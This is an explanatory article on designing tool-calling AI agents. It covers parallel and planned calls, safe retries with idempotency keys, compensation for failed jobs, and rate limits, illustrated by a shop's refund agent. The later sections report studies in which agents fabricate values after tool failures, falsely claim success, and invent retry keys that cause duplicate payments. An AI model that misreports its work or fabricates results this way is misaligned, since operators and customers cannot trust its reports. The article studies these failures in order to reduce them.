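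The gains also depended on the model. With three calls per turn, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 38% to 39% correct and used a third fewer turns, while Qwen3-235B went from 8% to 11% but used almost three times as many turns.

Some of the extra calls were useful because they were redundant. In one task about university tuition, the scraping tool failed to retrieve a PDF, and the model that summarised its output made up an answer. The agent that made single calls accepted this answer, but the agent that made parallel calls received several conflicting made-up answers, so it searched again and found the right figure. Such redundancy is safe for searches, which only read data, but not for `issue_refund`.

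### Planning the whole graph in advance

A model can write out all its calls before any of them runs, rather than deciding turn by turn, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. In ReWOO (Xu et al., 2023), the harness filled in the placeholders and called the model again only to write the answer. LLMCompiler (Kim et al., 2024) represented the calls as a dependency graph so that independent ones could run in parallel. Newer work trains models to produce such graphs.

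In *GAP*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights to plan the order of its searches when a question requires several. Asked for the populations of the capitals of France and Germany, the model should plan to run two searches for the capitals at the same time, then two for the populations. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 7,000 example plans and trained the model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

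On four sets of multi-step questions, GAP answered 36.7% correctly on average, 0.9 percentage points more than the best comparison model. Its main benefit was speed. The table compares GAP with Search-R1, which makes one search at a time.

| Dataset | Turns, Search-R1 | Turns, GAP | Time, Search-R1 | Time, GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.27 | 1.78 | 248 s | 168 s |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 3.05 | 2.03 | 262 s | 206 s |

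On three sets of simpler questions, GAP did slightly worse than ZeroSearch, another search-trained model, as one would expect if there is little to run in parallel. GAP's graphs also leave out state dependencies, because they contain an arrow only if one step needs another's output as input. Those arrows are enough for searches, since searches don't change any state.

GAP's model writes each layer's searches after receiving the previous results, so it can fill in "Paris" itself. If a plan will run without the model, the model has to refer correctly to results that don't exist yet when it writes the plan. NESTful, a 2025 benchmark by Basu and colleagues, tests this skill. In one task, the first call turns a list of numbers into a string and the second tidies up that string, so the model has to write `$var1.output_0$` in the second call to refer to it.

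In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) used NESTful to test looped models, which pass their internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before writing each token. They trained looped and ordinary models on the same function-calling examples. In the table, the function score combines how many of the model's chosen functions were right with how many of the right functions it chose. The win rate is NESTful's main score and depends on executing the calls.

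| Model | Function score | Whole sequence correct | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Even models that nearly always picked the right functions rarely got the whole sequence right, so most of their errors were in the arguments and the connections between calls. The looped model's lead over Qwen3-4B is less impressive than it looks. The version of Qwen3-4B that its developer released has a win rate of 0.29, so the shared training recipe evidently suited Qwen badly.

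Other comparisons in the study better isolate the effect of the loops. When Popescu and colleagues ran the same looped model for more loops, its win rate generally rose. They also compared Llama-3.2-1B with a version that other researchers had converted to loop. On Berkeley leaderboard questions that require several independent calls to one function, the original's accuracy was 14% and the looped version's was 31%. When the model also had to choose among functions, accuracy rose only from 5% to 6%. Each additional loop increases the computation needed for every token.

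### How ParaAgent plans in layers

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights, based on Qwen3-4B, that can revise its graph as it works. It is designed for settings in which the agent doesn't know at the start which tools exist. The model alternates between exploration and execution. In exploration, it lists the capabilities that the task requires and runs a search for each one in parallel, with up to three tools returned per search. In execution, it lists the tools it will use, the dependencies between the calls and the order in which to run them. If the tools prove unsuitable, it goes back to exploration.

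The order comes from a method that Kahn published in 1962. If *V* is the set of calls still waiting, the next layer is

*L* = { *v* in *V* : no arrow from another call in *V* leads to *v* }

The agent runs all the calls in *L* together, removes them and their arrows from the graph, and repeats this until the graph is empty. For the refund, the method gives:

1. `get_order` and `get_customer`
2. `check_policy` and `check_shipment`
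3. `issue_refund`
4. `send_email`

The model writes each layer's calls in a new turn, after it receives the previous layer's results, so it can change the plan between layers. The refund would take the 25 seconds calculated above.

### The rewards that train ParaAgent

Yue and colleagues first trained the model on 10,906 worked examples from a system of five cooperating agents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 16,384 tasks, with eight attempts at each, and scored every attempt in three ways.

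The step reward is based on format. At each step, the agent earns one point for well-formed output and one for handling its plan correctly, such as writing a plan when it has none. The reward is the points earned divided by the maximum.

The phase reward concerns order. It compares the agent's plan with a large graph of dependencies between tools that the researchers had built beforehand:

*R*(phase) = *g* × average of *L*₁ × (0.1 + 0.2 *L*₂ + 0.2 *L*₃ + 0.5 *L*₄)

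The average is over the execution phases. *L*₁ is 1 if the agent found every tool in its plan through its searches, and 0 otherwise. *L*₂ is 1 if the plan lists every strict dependency in the graph and no unsupported ones. *L*₃ is 1 if the planned order respects the strict dependencies. *L*₄ is the share of planned tools that ran successfully after everything they strictly depend on had succeeded in an earlier turn. The factor *g* is the score of the final answer, limited to between 0 and 1, so the total is 0 whenever the final answer scores 0, even if the plan was good.

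Suppose the refund agent invents a tracking number and calls `check_shipment` in the first layer, while its other five calls run properly. The plan violates a strict dependency, so *L*₂ and *L*₃ are 0 and *L*₄ is 5/6. Even if the final answer satisfies the judge, the phase reward is 0.1 + 0.5 × 5/6 = 0.52, compared with 1 for the correct plan.

The trajectory reward concerns the outcome:

*R*(trajectory) = 0.1 × share of reference tools found + 0.4 × share called successfully + *R*(answer)

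A language model scores each answer from −0.5 to 1.5. An answer gets the full score if it is complete, faithful to the tool results and backed by enough evidence.

Yue and colleagues standardize the three rewards before adding them, because otherwise the one that varies most could dominate the sum. They subtract each reward's mean over the eight attempts and divide by its standard deviation, then add the results with weights of 1 for the trajectory, 0.5 for the phase and 0.25 for the step.

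### ParaAgent's results

The main test was ToolBench, with 765 tasks and 3,583 web services. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of two attempts, as judged by GPT-4.1. All the agents in the table could search for more tools as they worked.

| Agent | One tool (474 tasks) | Several, same category (230) | Several, same collection (61) | Average of the three |
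|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaAgent, 4B | 58.4 | 65.7 | 55.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4.1, parallel calls | 62.9 | 57.8 | 45.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1, one call per turn | 62.2 | 55.7 | 41.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, parallel calls | 31.0 | 32.2 | 24.6 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, one call per turn | 33.8 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 30.9 |

ParaAgent led on tasks with several tools, where order matters, and took fewer than four turns on average. Much of its overall lead comes from averaging across groups, which gives the 61 tasks in the smallest group as much weight as the 474 in the largest. With every task weighted equally, ParaAgent solved 60.4% and GPT-4.1 with parallel calls solved 60.0%. That is still notable for such a small model, though GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is no longer among the strongest.

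ParaAgent and DeepAgent, a larger agent, each solved 24% of the 50 tasks in API-Bank. The best GPT-4.1 agents solved 22%, which is one task fewer.

Yue and colleagues attribute the gains to how the agent organises its actions. Parallel calls alone did not help Qwen3-4B, which is consistent with that explanation. But ParaAgent was also trained on thousands of ToolBench tasks from outside the test set, while GPT-4.1 and the ordinary Qwen models received only prompts. The study doesn't include an agent trained on the same tasks to make one call at a time, which would show how much the parallel structure adds.

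It does include versions of ParaAgent with parts of the training removed. These figures count first attempts only:

| Training | ToolBench | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 22.1% | 16% |
| Worked examples only | 31.9% | 20% |
| Full training | 49.7% | 24% |
| Full, without the phase reward | 44.6% | 18% |
| Full, without the factor *g* | 40.6% | 20% |
| Full, rewards added before scaling | 47.0% | 14% |

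Without the phase reward, the agent used slightly fewer turns and failed more often. Yue and colleagues suggest that the agent was making calls before their inputs were ready.

### Can language models judge dependencies?

The reliability of the phase reward depends on the graph it uses. The graph covers 50,011 tools and has 147,503 arrows, of which 43,087 are strict and 104,416 are soft. A soft arrow means that the two tools often appear in that order, but the later one can run without the earlier one. Three language models voted on each candidate pair of tools, and a fourth broke ties. They worked from the tools' names, descriptions, required arguments and output fields, and did not run the tools.

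Yue and colleagues compared the scoring model's verdicts on answers with human labels, and 81% to 89% matched. They don't report a similar check of the arrows between tools. In 5,258 pairs of tools, arrows run in both directions. If both arrows in a pair are strict, neither tool can go first, but the paper doesn't report how many pairs have two strict arrows.

In *Bridging Tool Dependencies and Domain Knowledge*, Liu, Dong and Zhang (2025) tested how accurate such judgements are. They took 1,500 dependencies from ToolBench's reference plans and asked five models to find them from the tools' documentation. Precision is the share of a model's proposed dependencies that were correct, and recall is the share of the 1,500 that it found.

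| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude 4 | 79.9% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.4% | 73.2% |

At these rates of precision, between about 4,000 and 14,500 of ParaAgent's strict arrows would be wrong. The true number may well be lower, because Yue and colleagues used newer models and combined the models' votes. But Liu and colleagues defined a dependency as one tool being able to use another's output, so we can learn little from their figures about state dependencies.

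ParaAgent's judges were instructed to look for state dependencies, such as having to create a document before adding a table to it. Yue and colleagues don't report how many strict arrows are of this kind. To call a dependency strict, a judge had to name the required argument and the field or state that the earlier tool produces. By that standard, the arrow from `check_shipment` to `issue_refund` would probably be soft, since the refund tool can run without the check. The reward doesn't require plans to respect soft arrows, so an agent that issued the refund and checked the shipment at the same time could earn the full phase reward. The answer judge might not penalize this either, because its instructions are to assess completion and evidence, "not safety, legality, or ethics".

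The simulated tools used in training add to the problem. The model that simulates them receives only a tool's documentation and the current request, so it has no record of earlier calls. A request to add a table to a document that doesn't exist could get a plausible reply, and the agent would not learn from the error that a real service would return.

Success dropped without the phase reward, which is evidence that the graph helps as a training signal. The drop is weaker evidence that the graph's arrows are correct, because removing the reward also removes the checks on whether the agent found its tools and ran them successfully. Neither result would justify letting the graph decide when a payment can run.

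### Declaring what each tool reads and writes

Developers can also state dependencies themselves. Feng and colleagues built AsyncFC, a layer of software between the model and its tools that starts each call as soon as it is safe. When the model writes a call, AsyncFC immediately returns a placeholder for the result and runs the tool in the background. The model can keep writing and use the placeholder as an argument in later calls. If it needs the actual value, it outputs a request to wait.

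AsyncFC decides which calls may overlap from the developer's declarations of what each tool reads and writes. For example, the shop could declare that `issue_refund` writes to `payments/A-1043` and that `send_email` reads from it. AsyncFC would then hold the email until the refund finished, even though neither call contains an argument from the other. If a tool has no declaration, AsyncFC assumes that it may read and write everything and runs it strictly in order, which takes longer. An incomplete declaration can let two calls overlap when they shouldn't.

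Feng and colleagues give the greatest possible speed-up as

*R* = (*T*(model) + *T*(tools)) / max(*T*(model), *T*(critical path))

For the refund with six turns, this ratio is (24 + 11) / max(24, 8), or about 1.46, so 35 seconds would fall to 24. In tests, AsyncFC made agents 1.26 times as fast on web searches and 1.40 times as fast on programming tasks, without loss of accuracy.

The refund agent can't safely reach the maximum, because it would have to request the payment before it knew where the parcel was. AsyncFC would not prevent this, because `check_shipment` reads the carrier's data and `issue_refund` writes to the payment account, so their declarations don't overlap. To guarantee that the check comes first, the shop would need a rule that blocks the refund until the check has succeeded.

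### Calling tools from a program

A model can also write a short program that makes the calls. In Anthropic's version, the developer marks the tools that programs may call, and the model writes Python code that runs in an isolated environment. Whenever the code reaches a tool call, it pauses, and the harness receives the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the program. Only the program's final output enters the model's context. A simplified program for the refund could look like this:

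```python
async def locate_parcel():
    order = await get_order("A-1043")
    shipment = await check_shipment(order["tracking"])
    return order, shipment

async def find_rules():
    customer = await get_customer("C-218")
    return await check_policy(customer["country"])

(order, shipment), policy = await asyncio.gather(
    locate_parcel(), find_rules())

if shipment["status"] == "lost" and policy["refund_allowed"]:
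    await issue_refund("A-1043", order["price"])
    await send_email("C-218", "We have refunded your lamp.")
else:
    print(order, shipment, policy)
```

The command `asyncio.gather` runs the two functions side by side, and `await` makes the program wait for a result. Each check starts as soon as its own input arrives, so the tools take 8 seconds. If the model takes 4 seconds to write the program, the total is 12 seconds, though a program this long would probably take longer to write than a single call.

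The code makes the order explicit, but the model still has to choose the right order. If the model had put `issue_refund` and `send_email` inside one `gather`, Python would have run them concurrently without raising an error about the order.

Programs are especially useful for large amounts of data. In Anthropic's example, an agent looks for employees who exceeded their travel budgets. It fetches more than 2,000 expense items for 20 people. A program adds them up and returns only the names of the two or three who overspent. In the company's internal tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of finding internal information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public benchmark for assistants. Anthropic considers programs less useful when the model should reason about the intermediate results itself.

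### Reacting to a surprising result

Suppose `check_shipment` shows that a neighbour accepted the parcel an hour ago. Whether the agent can use this information depends on when the model next receives a result. The times below exclude the final answer and assume 4 seconds for each turn, including the turn when the model writes a plan or program.

| Method | Model turns | Total time | When the agent can change course |
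|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 6 | 35 s | After every call |
| One layer per turn | 4 | 25 s | After every layer |
| Graph in advance, run without the model | 1 | 12 s | After the whole graph, unless the harness stops it |
| Program | 1 | 12 s | At conditions that the model wrote beforehand |

The fixed graph would pay the refund regardless. The program above would print the results and leave the decision to the model, because the status isn't "lost". But if the carrier marked the parcel as lost and added a note that a driver had just found it, the program would ignore the note and pay the refund.

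After the model receives the surprising result, it has to repair its plan. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested this with 10,626 partly executed plans that contained errors. For each one, the model had to explain what had gone wrong and write a corrected graph. The scores below, out of 100, are for plans with errors only in the latest round.

| Model | Valid graph | Diagnosis | Replanning | Tasks completed |
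|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 55.2 | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.3 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.5 | 81.8 | 41.2 | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.9 | 46.2 | 29.8 | 89.3% |

Models completed most tasks despite scoring poorly on replanning. The replanning score falls when a model makes unnecessary changes or takes extra rounds, so a model can lose points and still reach the goal.

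Errors in call order were also harder to diagnose than errors in arguments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84.3 for diagnosis when a parameter was wrong and 72.6 when a dependency was wrong. GPT-4o mini scored 57.4 and 34.9. Guan and colleagues used simulated tools, so real services may produce different errors.

The refund agent can combine two of the methods to save time. The model first writes a program that runs the four reads in 4 seconds and returns all the results. It then decides whether the shop should pay and, if so, writes a second program that issues the refund and then sends the email. Including the model's two turns of 4 seconds each, this takes 16 seconds. That is 4 seconds slower than the single program, but the model can read the driver's note before any money leaves the account.

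## What happens when a call fails or runs twice?

Suppose the refund agent has made all its checks and calls `issue_refund` for 40 dollars, but no reply arrives. The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout to the model. The request may never have reached the payment service. The service may have paid the refund, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue and run later. The agent receives the same timeout in all three cases, so it can't tell whether the refund has been paid.

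The table shows how much the customer eventually receives. An idempotency key is a label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request.

| What the agent does | Refund never ran | Refund ran, reply lost | Refund still in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries as a new request | 40 dollars | 80 dollars | 80 dollars |
| Gives up | Nothing | 40 dollars | 40 dollars |
| Retries with the original key | 40 dollars | 40 dollars | 40 dollars |

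Giving up can also lead to a double payment. If the agent tells the customer that the refund failed, the customer may complain again, and another agent may pay a second time.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) says a retry is justified if the agent has proof that the original attempt had no effect and can't have one later, or if the service guarantees that a repeated call won't take effect a second time. An agent that retries a payment when neither condition holds may still pay the right amount by luck.

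### Automatic retries

A service that returns a "too many requests" error has normally refused the call, so the harness can wait and retry without repeating the action, though many agents retrying at once can overload the service. Agent frameworks differ in who decides whether to retry. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's framework retries a failed tool up to three times, while OpenAI's Agents SDK turns the error into a message to the model.

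Automatic retries are dangerous when they include timeouts. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes with simulated services for billing, email, tickets and other work. Li made selected calls fail and compared the agents' actions with a record of what the services had done. When a software layer silently retried timeouts and server errors, the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

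### Checking before a retry

A more careful agent first finds out whether the refund went through. The shop could give it a read-only tool that lists recent refunds.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) builds this check into a wrapper around the tools. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper compares the current data with the intended result and returns true, false or unknown. It repeats the call only if the answer is false. The check has to cover the whole result, because a payment record may exist with the wrong amount. The wrapper reduced duplicates in a test with one Gemini model and two tasks. However, the agents without the wrapper were told to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit.

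Li's experiment shows when checking works. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent caused a duplicate.

| What went wrong | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action ran, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action ran, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still on its way | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

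After a timeout, frontier models nearly always checked whether the action had run, which prevented a duplicate if it had. If the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the retry created a duplicate. GPT-6 Astra did best in this situation but still caused duplicates in 25% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

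An unreliable check can be worse than none. Some of the simulated services took two or three minutes to list a new record. When agents checked the listing after a lost reply and then retried, they caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the listing was slow and 0.8% when it was immediate. If a service had no listing, the frontier models usually asked a human operator, and their overall duplicate rate was 13%, compared with 28–31% for similar services that they could check. The simulated operator could see exactly what had happened, but a shop employee might not be able to.

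### Why no check is always enough

Li also proves that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one refund. Suppose the agent follows some policy of checking and waiting. If the original request never ran, the agent must eventually retry, or the customer will never get the money. *T* is the longest time before this retry, and *λ* is the delay before a new refund appears in the listing.

Now suppose the original request is still on its way and will run after a delay *δ* longer than *T* + *λ*. Until the agent retries, every check gives the same answer as if the request had never run. So the agent retries in this case too, and the customer ends up with 80 dollars once the original runs. A longer wait only increases the delay needed to make the policy fail.

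The argument fails if the service guarantees that no request will run more than Δ seconds after the client sent it. The agent can then wait Δ + *λ* seconds and trust the listing. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents that waited 120 seconds before checking succeeded in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even agents that waited an hour succeeded in only 84%, and episodes took 49.9 simulated minutes on average. When the harness attached idempotency keys, agents succeeded in 94% of episodes and took 1.5 minutes.

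### How idempotency keys work

Suppose the payment service accepts a key with each refund. The process is as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for this refund, such as `refund-A-1043-1`, and saves it with the arguments.
2. The harness sends the call with the key.
3. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service records it with the arguments, pays the refund and saves the result.
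4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same arguments with the same key.
5. The service finds the key and returns the saved result without paying again. If the repeat arrives before the delayed original, the service pays for the repeat and ignores the original.

The first attempt must include a key, because a key added on the retry can't identify the earlier request. The guarantee also lasts only as long as the service keeps its keys. If it deletes them after 24 hours, a later retry could repeat the payment.

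Li tested four models first with the original services, where only a few tools accepted keys, and then with keys available for every write that needed one. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes, and duplicates became much less common:

| What went wrong | Keys on a few tools | Keys on every write that needed one |
|---|---|---|
| The action ran, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The request was still on its way | 61% | 9% |
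| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When requests were still in transit, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did. In two more cases, the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to use the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, the prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and explained the service's guarantee, but also showed an unrelated key. When the prompt labeled the unrelated key "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases, used the wrong key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly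 every time.

The harness should therefore create the key and keep the model from changing it. It also has to recognise when a new call from the model is a retry. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the call itself:

*k* = hash(agent, action, arguments, time interval)

A hash turns any input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code. If the harness repeats an identical call within the same interval, the key stays the same and the service can recognize the retry. But suppose `issue_refund` takes a reason, and the model changes "parcel lost" to "parcel never arrived" when it retries. Under the formula, the key would change, and the service would treat the call as another refund. A retry in the next interval would cause the same problem if the wrapper recalculated the key.

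A retry that keeps the key but changes the arguments is safer, because a service that follows the rules of Stripe, a payment company, rejects it. The harness should then resend the call with the arguments it saved. If the shop wants to pay a second refund, the harness needs a new key, so the key has to identify the intended payment rather than the text of the call.

### Broken connections in the Model Context Protocol

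The July 2026 revision of MCP makes the choice of key more important. Under the previous version, a client could reconnect after a broken response stream and receive the messages it had missed. The revision removes this feature, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. A broken stream now loses the request, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier, even though the tool may already have run.

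We can infer that the protocol's request number can't prevent a duplicate refund, because the repeat has a different number. The protocol no longer has sessions to connect the two requests either. The simplest solution is to put an idempotency key in the tool's own arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A-1043",
    "amount": 40,
    "idempotency_key": "refund-A-1043-1"
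  }
}
```

The harness can leave the key field out of the definition the model receives and insert the key before sending the call. The payment server must store the key where every copy of the server can read it. If the shop allows only one refund per order, the order number could serve as the key.

An optional extension to the protocol lets a server return a handle for a long task, which the client can use to check the task's progress. This helps if the connection breaks after the handle arrives, but if the handle is lost, the original problem remains.

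### Jobs that stop halfway

Keys make it safe to repeat one call, but a job with several writes can also fail partway through. For example, a travel agent may book a flight and a hotel and then find that there are no train tickets. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a method for such jobs in 1987. As Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, describe it, a saga divides a long job into smaller transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and pairs each with a compensation *C*ᵢ, a later action that reverses its effect. If *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

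*C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The train is *T*₃ here, so the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Unlike a single database transaction, a saga doesn't hide the intermediate steps. Other customers may find the hotel full until the cancellation goes through. The formula assumes that *T*ⱼ had no effect. If the train booking timed out, the system has to find out whether the booking succeeded before it can safely omit the train from the compensations. A cancellation can time out as well, so it needs its own idempotency key.

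### Why irreversible calls go last

How completely an agent can recover depends on the type of effect:

| Effect | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a file | Restore the old contents |
| Can only be offset | Booking a hotel with a cancellation fee | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Send a correction |

Li counts a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still out the extra money until the refund.

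Suppose an agent sends an email announcing a completed booking while *m* steps remain, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that a later failure makes the email wrong is

1 − *p*ᵐ

If an agent makes an irreversible call with three steps remaining, and each step has an independent 98% chance of success, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 5.9%. With no steps remaining, it is zero. Irreversible calls should therefore go last whenever the other steps don't depend on them. An email asking a customer for missing information, for example, has to go out before the steps that need the answer.

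The refund agent's dependency graph already puts the email last. Paying only after the checks follows the same rule, because money is hard to recover once the customer has it. Only one call can be last, so the agent should choose the order in which a failure between the two does less harm. Here the refund should go first, because a customer who gets the money without the email is better off than one who is told about a refund that wasn't paid. If only the email fails, the harness should retry it without issuing the refund again.

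### Undo for model actions

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GoEX* that models act first and people judge the results, arguing that an outcome is often easier to check than the code or call that produces it. This requires a way to undo mistakes. For example, their runtime, the software that executes the model's actions, could save a copy of an email before deleting it. It could also group actions so that if any failed, the system would return to its earlier state.

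An email can be recalled only briefly after it is sent, so *GoEX* adds damage confinement, which limits what the agent can do. A user might let an agent read email but not send it. The refund agent could similarly have a low limit on each payment.

SagaLLM records the current data, the inputs and outputs of each operation, the compensating action that would reverse it, and the dependencies between operations. If an operation fails, the system follows these dependencies to find which other operations it must reverse. Separate agents with short contexts check the plan against its constraints, because a model may fail to apply conditions stated earlier in a long conversation.

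Chang and Geng tested it on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, a family had to prepare Thanksgiving dinner, and someone had to watch the oven. When a flight was three hours late, Claude 3.7 wrote a new plan that left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive.

In another problem, friends were travelling to a wedding when an accident tripled travel times near the airport at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps completed actions in a log that later plans can't change, and recalculates only the remaining part of a journey:

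*T*(new) = *T*(elapsed) + *M* × *T*(affected)

For a 40-minute drive with 10 minutes completed and a threefold delay, the new time is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

The study supports keeping a record outside the model, but it compares individual plans and gives no success rates. Chang and Geng say that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet they show a feasible schedule that OpenAI's o1 produced without SagaLLM. The problems involved schedules, so the study doesn't show how well SagaLLM would cancel actual bookings.

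### How Atomix holds back irreversible effects

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a runtime that delays some effects until the whole job is ready. Developers write an adapter for each tool that states what the tool changes, how to recognise a repeat and how to reverse the effect. The adapter also assigns each effect to a class:

- **Reversible effects** happen immediately. If the job fails, Atomix compensates for them in reverse order. This class includes bookings with a cancellation fee.
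- **Bufferable effects**, such as changes to local files, wait in a temporary area. Atomix applies them if the job succeeds and discards them if it fails.
- **Irreversible effects**, such as emails and money transfers, wait until the job succeeds.

When an agent books a holiday, Atomix books the flight, hotel and car immediately and gives the agent the real confirmations. When the agent calls `send_email`, Atomix stores the message and tells the agent that the email is queued. If all the bookings succeed, Atomix closes the job to further changes, checks that no earlier conflicting work remains and sends the email. If a booking fails, Atomix cancels the others and deletes the message.

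Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own versions of other methods. Checkpoint and replay restores the agent's saved state and runs the calls again. Try-Confirm-Cancel makes a provisional change, then confirms or cancels it. The two middle columns give the share of 30 customer-service tasks that GPT-4.1 completed without duplicates or leftover changes when each call had a 10% or 30% chance of a fault. The last column, from a separate test, counts emails that went out when the job should have stopped them.

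| Method | 10% faults | 30% faults | Wrong emails, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Saga compensation | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No recovery method | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Atomix's lead over checkpoint and replay in completed tasks could easily be chance. In a larger comparison with 114 attempts and 10% faults, the completion rates were 58.8% for Atomix and 53.5% for checkpoint and replay, a difference still too small to separate them. The difference in wrong emails is much clearer, because replaying a job can send its email again and compensation can't retrieve an email already sent. Like Atomix, Try-Confirm-Cancel prevented every wrong email, but it needed about 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

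These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 wrong emails went out. The prototype also runs in a single process, and it can't make two irreversible effects happen together. If Atomix releases a bank transfer and the following email keeps failing, it can only record what went through and report the problem.

### How well agents recover and report failures

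Agents often recover from their own mistakes if they can continue working. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents corrected 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. These figures cover many kinds of error, so they don't show how often an agent would recover when the reply to a payment call is lost.

The agent's final report is a poor guide to whether it recovered. In Li's experiment, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate. An agent that saw no sign of the duplicate may have had no reason to doubt its report, but agents also report success falsely when the failure is visible. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses after a visible tool failure. Among the three models tested first, the rate was 85% when the prompt forced a choice and close to zero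 when the wording was neutral.

Clearer error messages help agents handle failed calls. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that 10% to 25% of agents' answers, depending on the prompt, contained a made-up value or a made-up excuse for not giving one. Most of these inventions occurred when the tool's response didn't mark the call as failed. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state reduced them about tenfold. The refund agent's harness should mark a timeout as an error and state that the outcome is unknown, because the agent could mistake an empty result for an ordinary answer.

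Some agents say they have finished without making the necessary change. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed runs on the AppWorld benchmark. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures included a false claim of success. Often the agent had read the data but changed nothing. Language models that judged the runs tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. To find out whether the customer got the 40 dollars, the shop should look up the refund's idempotency key in the payment service's records.

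## What happens when agents compete for limited capacity?

After a storm delays thousands of parcels, the shop may have hundreds of refund agents running at once. They all call `check_shipment`, and the carrier accepts only a limited number of calls per minute. Agents that run commands on the same computer also compete for its processor and memory. Other tools can serve only one agent at a time. For example, if two programming agents installed different versions of the shop's software on the same test machine, they would spoil each other's tests.

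### How retries make overload worse

Many services enforce a rate limit. In *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, a server accepts a call only if

*N* < *L*

where *N* is the number of calls it has accepted from the same credential and network address in the last *W* seconds, and *L* is the limit. It refuses any other call with the code 429, which means "too many requests", and should say how long to wait if it can.

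Suppose the carrier serves 60 calls a minute, new work arrives at 120 calls a minute, and the agents resend every refused call in the next minute:

| Minute | New calls | Resent calls | Total arriving | Served | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 | 120 | 180 | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 5 | 120 | 240 | 360 | 60 | 300 |

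In minute *n*, 60(*n* + 1) calls arrive. Over the five minutes, the carrier serves 300 calls and refuses 900.

This calculation assumes that new work keeps arriving just as fast and that no agent gives up. With a fixed number of agents, the load would level off, because an agent waiting for a result usually makes no new calls. But if the shop starts a new agent for every complaint, new calls keep arriving while earlier agents wait.

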